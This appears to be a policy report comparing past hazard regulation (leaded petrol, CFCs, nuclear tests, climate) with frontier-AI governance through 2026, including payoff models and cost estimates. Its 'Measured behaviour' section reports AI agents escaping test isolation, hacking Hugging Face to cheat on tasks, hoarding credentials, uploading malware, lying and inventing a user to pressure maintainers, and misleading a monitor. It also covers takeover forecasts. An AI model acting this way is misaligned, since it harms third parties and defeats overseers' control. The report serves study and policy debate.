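| Antibiotics for growth in farm animals | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | About 25 (Britain); 41 to a full ban (Sweden) |
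| Antibiotics for treating people | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No treaty after 81 |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | 23 (states without them) |
| Nuclear tests above ground | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | 9 (from the Bikini accident) |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No clear first warning; treaty in 1972 |
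| Recombinant DNA | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | 2 (publicly funded laboratories) |
| Mirror bacteria | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | None after 2 |
| Acid rain | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | 18 (treaty) |
| CFCs | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 (American sprays); 13 (treaty) |
| Climate change | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | 18 (Kyoto) |

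Whether a cheap substitute existed separates the successes from the failures better than any other feature. Refiners could make petrol without lead, farmers could raise pigs without growth promoters, and nuclear powers could test underground. Doctors had nothing to replace antibiotics, and in 1997 most countries had no affordable replacement for coal and oil. Whether a country would gain from acting alone divides the cases in a similar way, partly because a cheap substitute makes that gain more likely.

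Firm evidence does not separate the successes from the failures. Governments knew more about climate change in 1997 than they had known about CFCs in 1987, and biologists restricted recombinant DNA research on little more than a suspicion. This appears to conflict with the two databases, in which understanding the problem mattered a great deal. One explanation is that governments can start to act on a credible suspicion but need better knowledge to make an agreement work. The European countries that signed the 1979 convention on air pollution could not share out the cuts sensibly until they knew where each country's sulphur was landing. The experts' hindsight may also explain some of the difference.

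How easily compliance can be checked seems to affect whether governments keep to limits more than whether they agree to them. The Biological Weapons Convention is binding but has no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it for about two decades. The effect of enforcement is less clear. The ozone treaty had means of enforcement and worked well, but the nuclear powers that joined the test ban stopped testing above ground even though that treaty had none.

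The nuclear treaties covered little of what the first warnings were about, partly because nuclear weapons had military value. Governments banned the tests that spread fallout over their own citizens, and most states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. But five powers kept their weapons and could go on developing them through underground tests.

Leaded petrol is the clearest exception to the pattern. It has the best ratings in the table, but its binding limit took longer than any other. Most of its advantages already existed in 1925, when three linked companies controlled the American additive, a country could protect its own people without a treaty, and inspectors could have tested petrol. But the makers had good reason to fight a limit and paid for nearly all the research, and no agency had clear power to overrule them.

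Climate change is an exception in the opposite direction. It has some of the worst ratings in the table, but governments agreed the first binding limits in 18 years, as quickly as for acid rain. They could agree that soon because the Kyoto Protocol required little of most countries. Canada, which had to make large cuts, ignored its cap. The features therefore predict whether limits reduce the hazard better than they predict how soon governments adopt limits.

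The delays are approximate. Counting from Eville Gorham's first work on acid rain in 1955 instead of Odén's article in 1967 would lengthen the acid rain delay from 18 years to 30. The date of the warning also mattered for reasons unrelated to the seven features. The United States set up its Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, almost half a century after the first warning about leaded petrol and four years before the warning about CFCs. This timing could explain much of the difference between the two delays.

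### Why the features cannot be added up

The features affect one another, so counting the "yes" entries for each case can mislead. Mitchell points out that governments tend to ban an activity when reasonably cheap alternatives exist and to slow its growth when they don't. If bans appear to work better than weaker limits, the alternatives may be the reason. He also cites earlier research comparing the ozone treaty with the one on trade in endangered species. A limited number of factories made CFCs, while millions of people could smuggle animals or plants. The small number of factories made CFCs easier to monitor and also influenced the rules governments chose. Few producers, easy checking and workable trade penalties are therefore linked, rather than separate, reasons for the ozone treaty's success.

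Substitutes are a particular problem because the table rates them at the time limits came in. By then, companies had often begun to develop them in response to actual or expected regulation. Rating them at the time of the first warning would weaken the pattern. CFC sprays would still have a cheap substitute, but most other uses of CFCs would not. The rating for leaded petrol would depend on whose figure for the price of alcohol one believed. If a government had waited in 1974 for good replacements for every use of CFCs, it might have waited indefinitely, because companies had little reason to develop them.

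A concentrated industry can hinder or help action. The European Environment Agency argues that monopolies in leaded petrol and CFCs prolonged the harm and held back alternatives, because the products' prices did not include the damage they did. A few large companies can also organise opposition more easily than thousands of small ones. But one large company can do a lot to end a hazard if it changes sides, as General Motors did over leaded petrol. Which side companies take depends on what they expect to gain or lose, so it cannot be predicted by counting producers.

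One way to reduce these problems is to compare activities within a single case, where the science, the governments and the period are much the same. Sandler (2017), in *Environmental cooperation*, compared pairs of treaties, including Montreal and Kyoto, but ozone depletion and climate change differ in nearly every feature in the table. CFC sprays and CFC refrigerants are a closer match. The United States banned most of the sprays within four years of the warning, when manufacturers could already switch to propane or pumps, but it did not limit refrigerants until the Montreal treaty. Similarly, European governments banned antibiotics as growth promoters but left doctors free to prescribe them, and the nuclear powers stopped testing above ground but continued below it. In all three pairs, governments first restricted the use that people could most easily replace. These comparisons are still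 imperfect because tests above ground were also easier to detect, and few people would consider spray cans essential.

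## Warnings about frontier AI and the response, 2023–2026

Nobody yet knows whether the warning about frontier AI is right, so governments have to respond without the hindsight they now have about leaded petrol. The warning has two parts. The first is that AI systems more capable than people might pursue goals nobody intended and that people might be unable to stop them, which researchers call loss of control. The second is that people might use such systems to do mass harm, for example by designing a pathogen. A government can reduce misuse by restricting access to a model, but loss of control could begin inside the company that trains the model, before anyone else has used it.

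### Seventy-five years of warnings

Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and should be expected to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that a machine might act too fast for people to intervene, so people had better be sure it had the right purpose. I. J. Good added in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these arguments to a wide audience, though the machines they described still did not exist.

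In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. That May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The leading researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported both. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the heads of all the major AI companies supported the May statement, which asked for no restrictions, but Elon Musk was the only one of them who had backed the pause. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. No head of an AI company had signed the call by that October.

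The nearest equivalent to the IPCC's assessments is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned in 2023 and Bengio chairs. Its first full edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The report concluded that AI systems at the time could not cause loss of control. The second edition, in February 2026, found that the relevant abilities were improving and that models had become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them.

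On 28 July 2026 staff of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the most advanced work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 signatories, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In an early tally, signatories made up roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter was too soft. In September Pachocki went further. Axios'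 *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that no company had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer".

The bluntest warning came in Toronto in November, from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training models on people's ratings. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton said superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems would "call the shots" as people do today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen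 trying to stop the US military.

### Measured behaviour

In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest case. In July, OpenAI models that were supposed to have no internet access got around the controls. They shared discoveries on a message board they had improvised and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

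The agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers to test tasks, mostly ones that looked impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised. Others stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This finding comes closest to the prediction by Bostrom and others that a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and access.

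Anthropic found four similar incidents, in which its models attacked real systems after a mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told there was no internet access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of code, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but changed its mind after replaying parts of the records with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 usually continued, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but found no sign that they had hidden their actions or pursued any goal beyond the assigned task.

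How often such behaviour occurs depends heavily on the conditions. Anthropic searched about 141,000 runs in which the model could have reached the internet and found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. But in a simulated task with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Before taking such an action, the newer models always stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30 per cent rate may not apply to real systems.

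A separate case involved deliberate deception. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported it on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had intentionally given Mythos 5 internet access. In Christiano's account, the model posted malicious code to a real software project and, when a person stood in its way, lied and invented another user to pressure the project's maintainers.

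Broader statistics add little. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The count mixes privacy complaints with security failures, and it would have risen anyway as more people used AI and more journalists wrote about it.

### Forecasts and doubts

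The claim that AI systems will take control is a forecast, and no experiment has measured its probability. Christiano, an OpenAI board member, puts the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026). Soares describes experts as divided between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and those who put it above 90 per cent. These are personal judgements about something that has never happened, so there is no record to check them against.

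Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers will build limits into AI as they do into other machines. This may be true, but it offers little reassurance, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test and needed no wish to dominate anyone. He has also argued that language models cannot really plan, which is hard to reconcile with agents that combined several previously unknown security flaws over many days.

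Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. They think ordinary precautions, such as limiting what a system can reach, will do more good than drastic restrictions. Anthropic's incidents partly support this view, since the company believes none would have happened if its partner had isolated the tests properly. OpenAI's incident is evidence against it, because the models got through the isolation that was in place.

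Other critics accept the facts but draw a different lesson from them. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about a rogue AI steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. AI companies may well gain from making their products sound formidable, but Hugging Face had reported the break-in before anyone could use it for publicity. According to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, Hugging Face's chief executive wanted companies to be required to report such attacks publicly, but stopped short of supporting a government "kill switch". Bolt (2026), in *Even After an AI Cyberattack*, reports that by September the chief executive thought existing cybersecurity laws were probably enough.

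### The response, from Bletchley to Shenzhen

| Date | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Voluntary |
| May 2024 | Company safety promises at the Seoul summit | Voluntary |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act, in stages | Binding |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Voluntary |
| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Voluntary |
| September 2025 | California law | Binding |
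| December 2025 | New York law | Binding from 2027 |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Voluntary |
| By September 2026 | Illinois law | Binding |
| June 2026 | US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary |
| June 2026 | US export controls on two Anthropic models | Binding, for a few weeks |
| June–September 2026 | Bills in Congress | Proposed |
| September and November 2026 | US–China talks | Voluntary |

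At Bletchley Park, in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety plans, set their own risk limits, and not develop or release models whose risks they could not keep within those limits. The next summit, in Paris, focused more on investment, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its statement. The New Delhi summit also produced no binding limits.

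The EU's AI Act goes furthest, requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine those that do not comply. But *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), notes that France and Germany lobbied successfully to weaken the rules for these models. It also compares the €1 billion set aside for carrying out the whole act with the $527 billion the largest cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026.

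California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 before signing a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report critical incidents. New York has a similar law. These laws are binding, but they mainly require disclosure and set no limit on how capable a model may be, so they fall short of binding action in the sense used for CFCs or sulphur. According to a summary by Newsroom America, a September article in *MIT Technology Review* found that the 2026 attacks had exposed gaps in state AI laws and left regulators to rely on consumer protection law and lawsuits.

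*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary process for federal officials to review the most advanced models before release. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points to a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing. Ten days after the signing, the government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend two models entirely for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own.

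This was the strictest action any government had taken on frontier AI, and it came more than a month before OpenAI disclosed its incident. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the ban chaotic. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review scheme is voluntary in name only, and reports that officials finished the scheme's rules in August but did not publish them. Companies therefore have to meet a standard they cannot read. The controls also governed who could use a finished model, so they did not address loss of control during training or testing.

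The bodies the UN set up in 2025 can study and discuss AI but cannot restrict it. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limits on frontier models.

In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that rivalry between the United States and China had stalled talks on global rules, but that is now partly out of date. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported in September that the two countries would hold regular talks and open a channel for AI incidents. In November Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury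 secretary said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such commitment in any written statement from the talks.

### After the break-ins

OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot", and legislators reacted within days. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes two proposals from the same week. One would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that had escaped control. The other would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. In August a congressman sought to amend a bill before the House to include rules on containing models during tests, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language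 in FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that by October senators were also discussing whether developers should be liable for harm their models cause.

None of these bills had become law by early December. Senator Mark Warner had proposed compulsory government testing before OpenAI's disclosure, so the break-ins did not start the legislative effort. They acted as focusing events, but so far the practical changes have come mostly from the companies. OpenAI delayed some training runs and tightened its security, and Anthropic agreed to let METR, an independent testing group, investigate. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues,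 2026), the sponsors of the New York, Illinois and California laws admitted that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. They called on the companies to agree among themselves on a pace that outsiders could verify.

Five months is a short time in which to judge. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after Farman's team reported the ozone hole.

### Compared with ozone in 1985 and climate in 1988

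| | Ozone, 1985 | Climate, 1988 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Laboratory chemistry | Physics of heat and carbon dioxide | Training can reward cheating; no accepted theory of when this leads to loss of control |
| Observations | 40% less ozone over Halley Bay in October, cause unknown | Rising carbon dioxide and temperature | Unauthorised attacks during tests, with limited damage |
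| Forecasts | 2–4% of ozone lost eventually | 1.5–4.5°C of warming | From negligible risk to near-certain catastrophe |
| Time until serious harm | Decades | Decades | A few years, according to Christiano |

The evidence on AI is better than the evidence on ozone was in two respects. Molina and Rowland had not predicted the Antarctic hole, whereas AI researchers had warned for years that models would find unintended ways to score well, and OpenAI points to examples from a decade ago. Researchers can also rerun a model from any point in an incident and change one detail, which they cannot do with the atmosphere.

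The evidence linking what researchers have observed to the harm they fear is much weaker. Nobody can estimate how much the risk of an AI takeover would fall if companies halved the computing power they use for training, whereas in 1985 a chemist could estimate how much less chlorine would reach the stratosphere if factories halved their output of CFCs. Forecasts of warming in 1988 differed by a factor of three, while forecasts about AI differ over whether there is any serious danger. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups failed to cooperate under far less uncertainty than this.

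Better testing may not close the gap, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, a problem that does not arise when measuring ozone. Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems into treating the attack as part of a simulation.

### Does it take a disaster?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global AI rules may become possible only after a crisis. Their main examples are the Chernobyl accident, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, all of which led to new rules or institutions. They say a crisis weakens the opponents of action for a limited time, and governments use that time well only if they already have expertise, institutions and draft agreements. They treat the poorly coordinated response to COVID-19 as a warning of what happens without this preparation.

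The report's examples cannot show that a crisis is necessary, because they were chosen from cases that began with one. Several binding limits came without a disaster. The United States banned most CFC sprays before anyone had observed a loss of ozone, and Sweden banned antibiotic growth promoters at its farmers' request. A disaster is also not always enough. The deaths of workers making leaded petrol in 1924 interrupted its sale only briefly. Chernobyl's quickest results were two treaties, adopted five months after the accident, that required governments to report nuclear accidents promptly and set out how to help one another. Neither treaty limited how anyone built or ran a reactor.

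So far, without a disaster, governments have adopted disclosure rules for AI and, in Europe, duties to reduce risk, but no lasting limit on what companies may build. A serious accident might change that. Fallout from the nuclear test at Bikini helped to start talks on a test ban, although those talks took eight years.

Waiting for a disaster is also riskier with AI than it was with reactors or banks. Christiano defines a takeover as irreversible, so people could learn only from a smaller accident that came first. The July break-ins may have been such an accident, but they did little lasting damage, which gives legislators less reason to hurry.

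## What slowing frontier AI would cost, and who decides

A government that limits frontier AI before any disaster gives up benefits it can partly see, without being able to measure the protection it gains. Governments faced a similar choice over CFCs in 1987, but they expected those limits to cost little, and chemists already knew of promising replacements. AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on technology for which nobody has a replacement.

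### What could replace frontier models

People used CFCs to keep food cold or spray deodorant, and chemists could look for other molecules that did the same job without harming ozone. The benefit and the danger of frontier AI are much harder to separate. Customers want models that can work through long tasks with little supervision, and researchers fear that same ability. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software to repair them can also use those flaws to break in.

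Narrower systems are a partial substitute for general models. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps drug researchers, but it cannot write software or plan an attack. A government could restrict general models and leave such tools alone, but that would give up the work that earns AI companies most of their money. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year and attribute its growth to coding and other tasks that models carry out as agents.

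Companies could also keep building general models but scale them up more slowly. Users would keep the models they have and wait longer for better ones, which would be a small loss for many of them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed ones. It finds that either kind is good enough for tasks of less than eight hours.

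Of the ways to slow frontier AI, doing more safety work before each release gives up the least benefit. It can do a lot to prevent misuse, because outsiders can't misuse a model without access to it. But it does little to prevent loss of control if the company is already using the unreleased model for its own research.

The AI equivalent of a new refrigerant would be a model as capable as today's best that people could be confident of controlling. In 1986 DuPont could estimate how long its substitutes would take, but AI researchers have no reliable way to tell whether their methods for making models safer will work on much more capable ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, thinks that would take many years. Limits on AI might still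 speed up the search for a substitute, as the Montreal Protocol did for solvents and refrigerants, but a government imposing them could not count on one being found.

### A ban, a pause and a short delay

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet increased their capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would for the first time be more than the cash their operations bring in. He projects that American data centres will require about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 per cent of GDP a year, which is a larger share than the country spent on its canal, railway or motorway booms. Much of this spending is still only planned, but companies are increasingly financing it with leases and debt, and they would still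 owe those payments if a limit on frontier AI left the data centres idle.

Spending on AI is a poor measure of what a limit would cost, because some of the money and labour would go to other uses. It is also a poor measure of the benefits so far. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the United States with and without the boom. The country is spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and their equipment, yet the extra investment has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, or roughly $100 billion a year, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the effect of higher share prices, the gain is about 0.6 per cent. Furman considers the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large", and *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also finds only small effects so far.

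If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, according to the same model. That would be unpleasant but far short of a recession. However, the model assumes that the effects of a fall are roughly equal and opposite to those of a rise, and a sudden ban might do more damage if companies could not repay their debts.

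The larger loss would come in the future, and its size depends on how long a limit lasts. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is even partly right, a permanent ban would give up large benefits that a pause would only delay. The AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), falls between the two.

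A rough calculation shows why the length matters so much. Suppose AI would bring a steady stream of benefits, a catastrophe would destroy all of them, and the discount rate is 5 per cent a year. If the risk of catastrophe is $p$ without a one-year pause and $q$ with it, the pause is worth its cost when

$$\frac{1-q}{1.05} > 1-p$$

If the risk $p$ is 10 per cent, a one-year pause has to bring it below 5.5 per cent, while a six-week delay only has to bring it below about 9.5 per cent. The calculation leaves out the people who would die waiting for a cure and the people a catastrophe would kill. It also assumes that nobody else keeps developing frontier AI during the delay.

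*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Anthropic also promised not to use any model that advances the frontier for research on making AI more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

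*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these measures would achieve. For waiting periods, the project assumes that companies comply from now on.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
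| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

A six-week delay gains only a few days because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and all the figures are the middle of very wide ranges. The group also favours a much longer slowdown, so a low estimate suits its argument. But even if the true figure were five times as high, the delay would gain only about two weeks.

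Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That can be true too, since a company that waits alone may lose customers to rivals while the field as a whole hardly slows. The delay may also help in ways the forecast does not measure, because Anthropic said it needed the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Häggström (2026) is unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

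### Few leaders, with others close behind

The frontier AI industry, including its chip suppliers, is at least as concentrated as the CFC industry was. Four American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI) are at the centre of the argument over slowing down, and perhaps a dozen companies worldwide can build models near the frontier. Even fewer companies supply them. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips, while Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most of the others. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips for the American designers, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

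But followers are close behind the leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score on a common scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap in hacking ability is wider, at six to seven months, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real lead could be longer than these figures.

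If the leading American AI companies stopped and everyone else continued at the same pace, open-weight models would match today's best public models in about three months. The followers might slow down without leaders to learn from, but a limit on four companies would still not hold for long. A government can close a CFC factory, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The industry's concentration therefore helps governments limit the next generation of models much more than it helps them restrict the present one.

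### The United States, China and two beliefs about the danger

Whether a country gains from slowing down depends on what it fears. Suppose the United States and China each choose to race or go slow. If both go slow, each gets a payoff of 10. If only one races, it gets ahead and receives 14, while the other receives 4. If both race, neither gets ahead and each gets 10. But each country that races may lose control of its AI, and if either does, both get nothing.

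The table gives the American payoff for three beliefs about how likely a racing country is to lose control. The Chinese payoffs mirror these.

| | 5% risk | 40% risk | 70% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slow | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the United States races | 13.3 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| Only China races | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Both race | 9.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

At a risk of 5 per cent, the main danger is falling behind. The United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does. As in a prisoner's dilemma, both race and each gets a payoff of 9, instead of the 10 each would get if neither raced.

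At 40 per cent, the main danger is losing control. Racing alone is now worse than going slow together, because an American AI that escapes control harms Americans too. But if China races anyway, the United States still does better by racing. Each country does better by going slow if it is more than about 43 per cent sure that the other will too. At 70 per cent, each gains by going slow even if the other races, just as the United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if other countries didn't.

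These payoffs are invented, and the result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If losing control counts as −50 instead of zero, because it might kill everyone, the United States does better to join China in going slow once the risk exceeds about 6 per cent, and to go slow even alone once it exceeds 10 per cent. Two officials who agree on the risk could still disagree about whether to go slow because they differ on how bad losing control would be.

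Changing one government's mind is also not enough. If Chinese leaders put the risk at 5 per cent, they will race, and then even American leaders who put it at 40 per cent do better by racing too. Boudreaux and colleagues make a similar argument, cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make it stable and what they would gain from restraint.

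Amodei and the AI Futures Project both fear losing control of AI, but they disagree about how much the United States can do alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to slow down only as much as its lead over China allows, which he puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and to restrict China's access to chips to preserve that lead. Lifland replies that if making AI safe takes many years, no such lead is long enough. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If negotiations failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

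A leading AI company has one reason not to wait until just before it builds the most powerful systems to spend its lead on safety research: the lead may be gone by then. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, points out that Soviet spies got through even the Manhattan Project's security. He concludes that the company's main ideas would probably leak too, leaving it little time for that research.

### Companies that ask for limits

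On 30 November 2026, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Under these limits, companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's proposal for a global pact to keep AI under human control. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe these statements and note that the companies had signed only a voluntary accord, at the White House in September. They also report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic widely believe the strongest models in internal use are now too dangerous to release.

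DuPont reversed its position in 1986 and, like Anthropic and OpenAI, asked for rules that would bind its competitors. It had concluded that it could do well under them. But DuPont had other products and hoped to sell replacements for CFCs, while Anthropic and OpenAI have no other business. This makes their calls for rules more surprising than DuPont's, and gives them a stronger reason to keep building while they wait for a law. When DuPont endorsed limits, it still denied that CFCs posed an imminent danger, whereas the AI companies say openly that their products may become uncontrollable.

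*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter from AI company staff, explains how someone could sincerely want a limit but not adopt it alone. Each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The same logic applies to Barrett's treaties, but it is also a convenient excuse. A company's unilateral sacrifices are therefore better evidence of its motives than its requests to governments. Anthropic has shown some willingness to make such sacrifices, though so far only small ones.

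David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its own regulation to keep out competitors. He argues that large companies can easily afford audits and risk assessments, while the makers of small custom models cannot. Some supporters of regulation share part of this worry, including Noah (2026), who warns in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI* against leaving the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI.

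Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Amodei's waiting period and embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with much the same access as employees) are also aimed at frontier companies, so they should mainly burden firms like his own. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying a federal law should not shield companies from lawsuits, which a company seeking only protection would be unlikely to request.

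The charge still has some basis. In September Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A limit that slowed every company equally might well preserve their current ranking. But DuPont also expected to profit from the Montreal Protocol, and the treaty still protected the ozone layer. Legislators can judge whether a rule would reduce the danger by looking at what it requires, without determining its supporters' motives.

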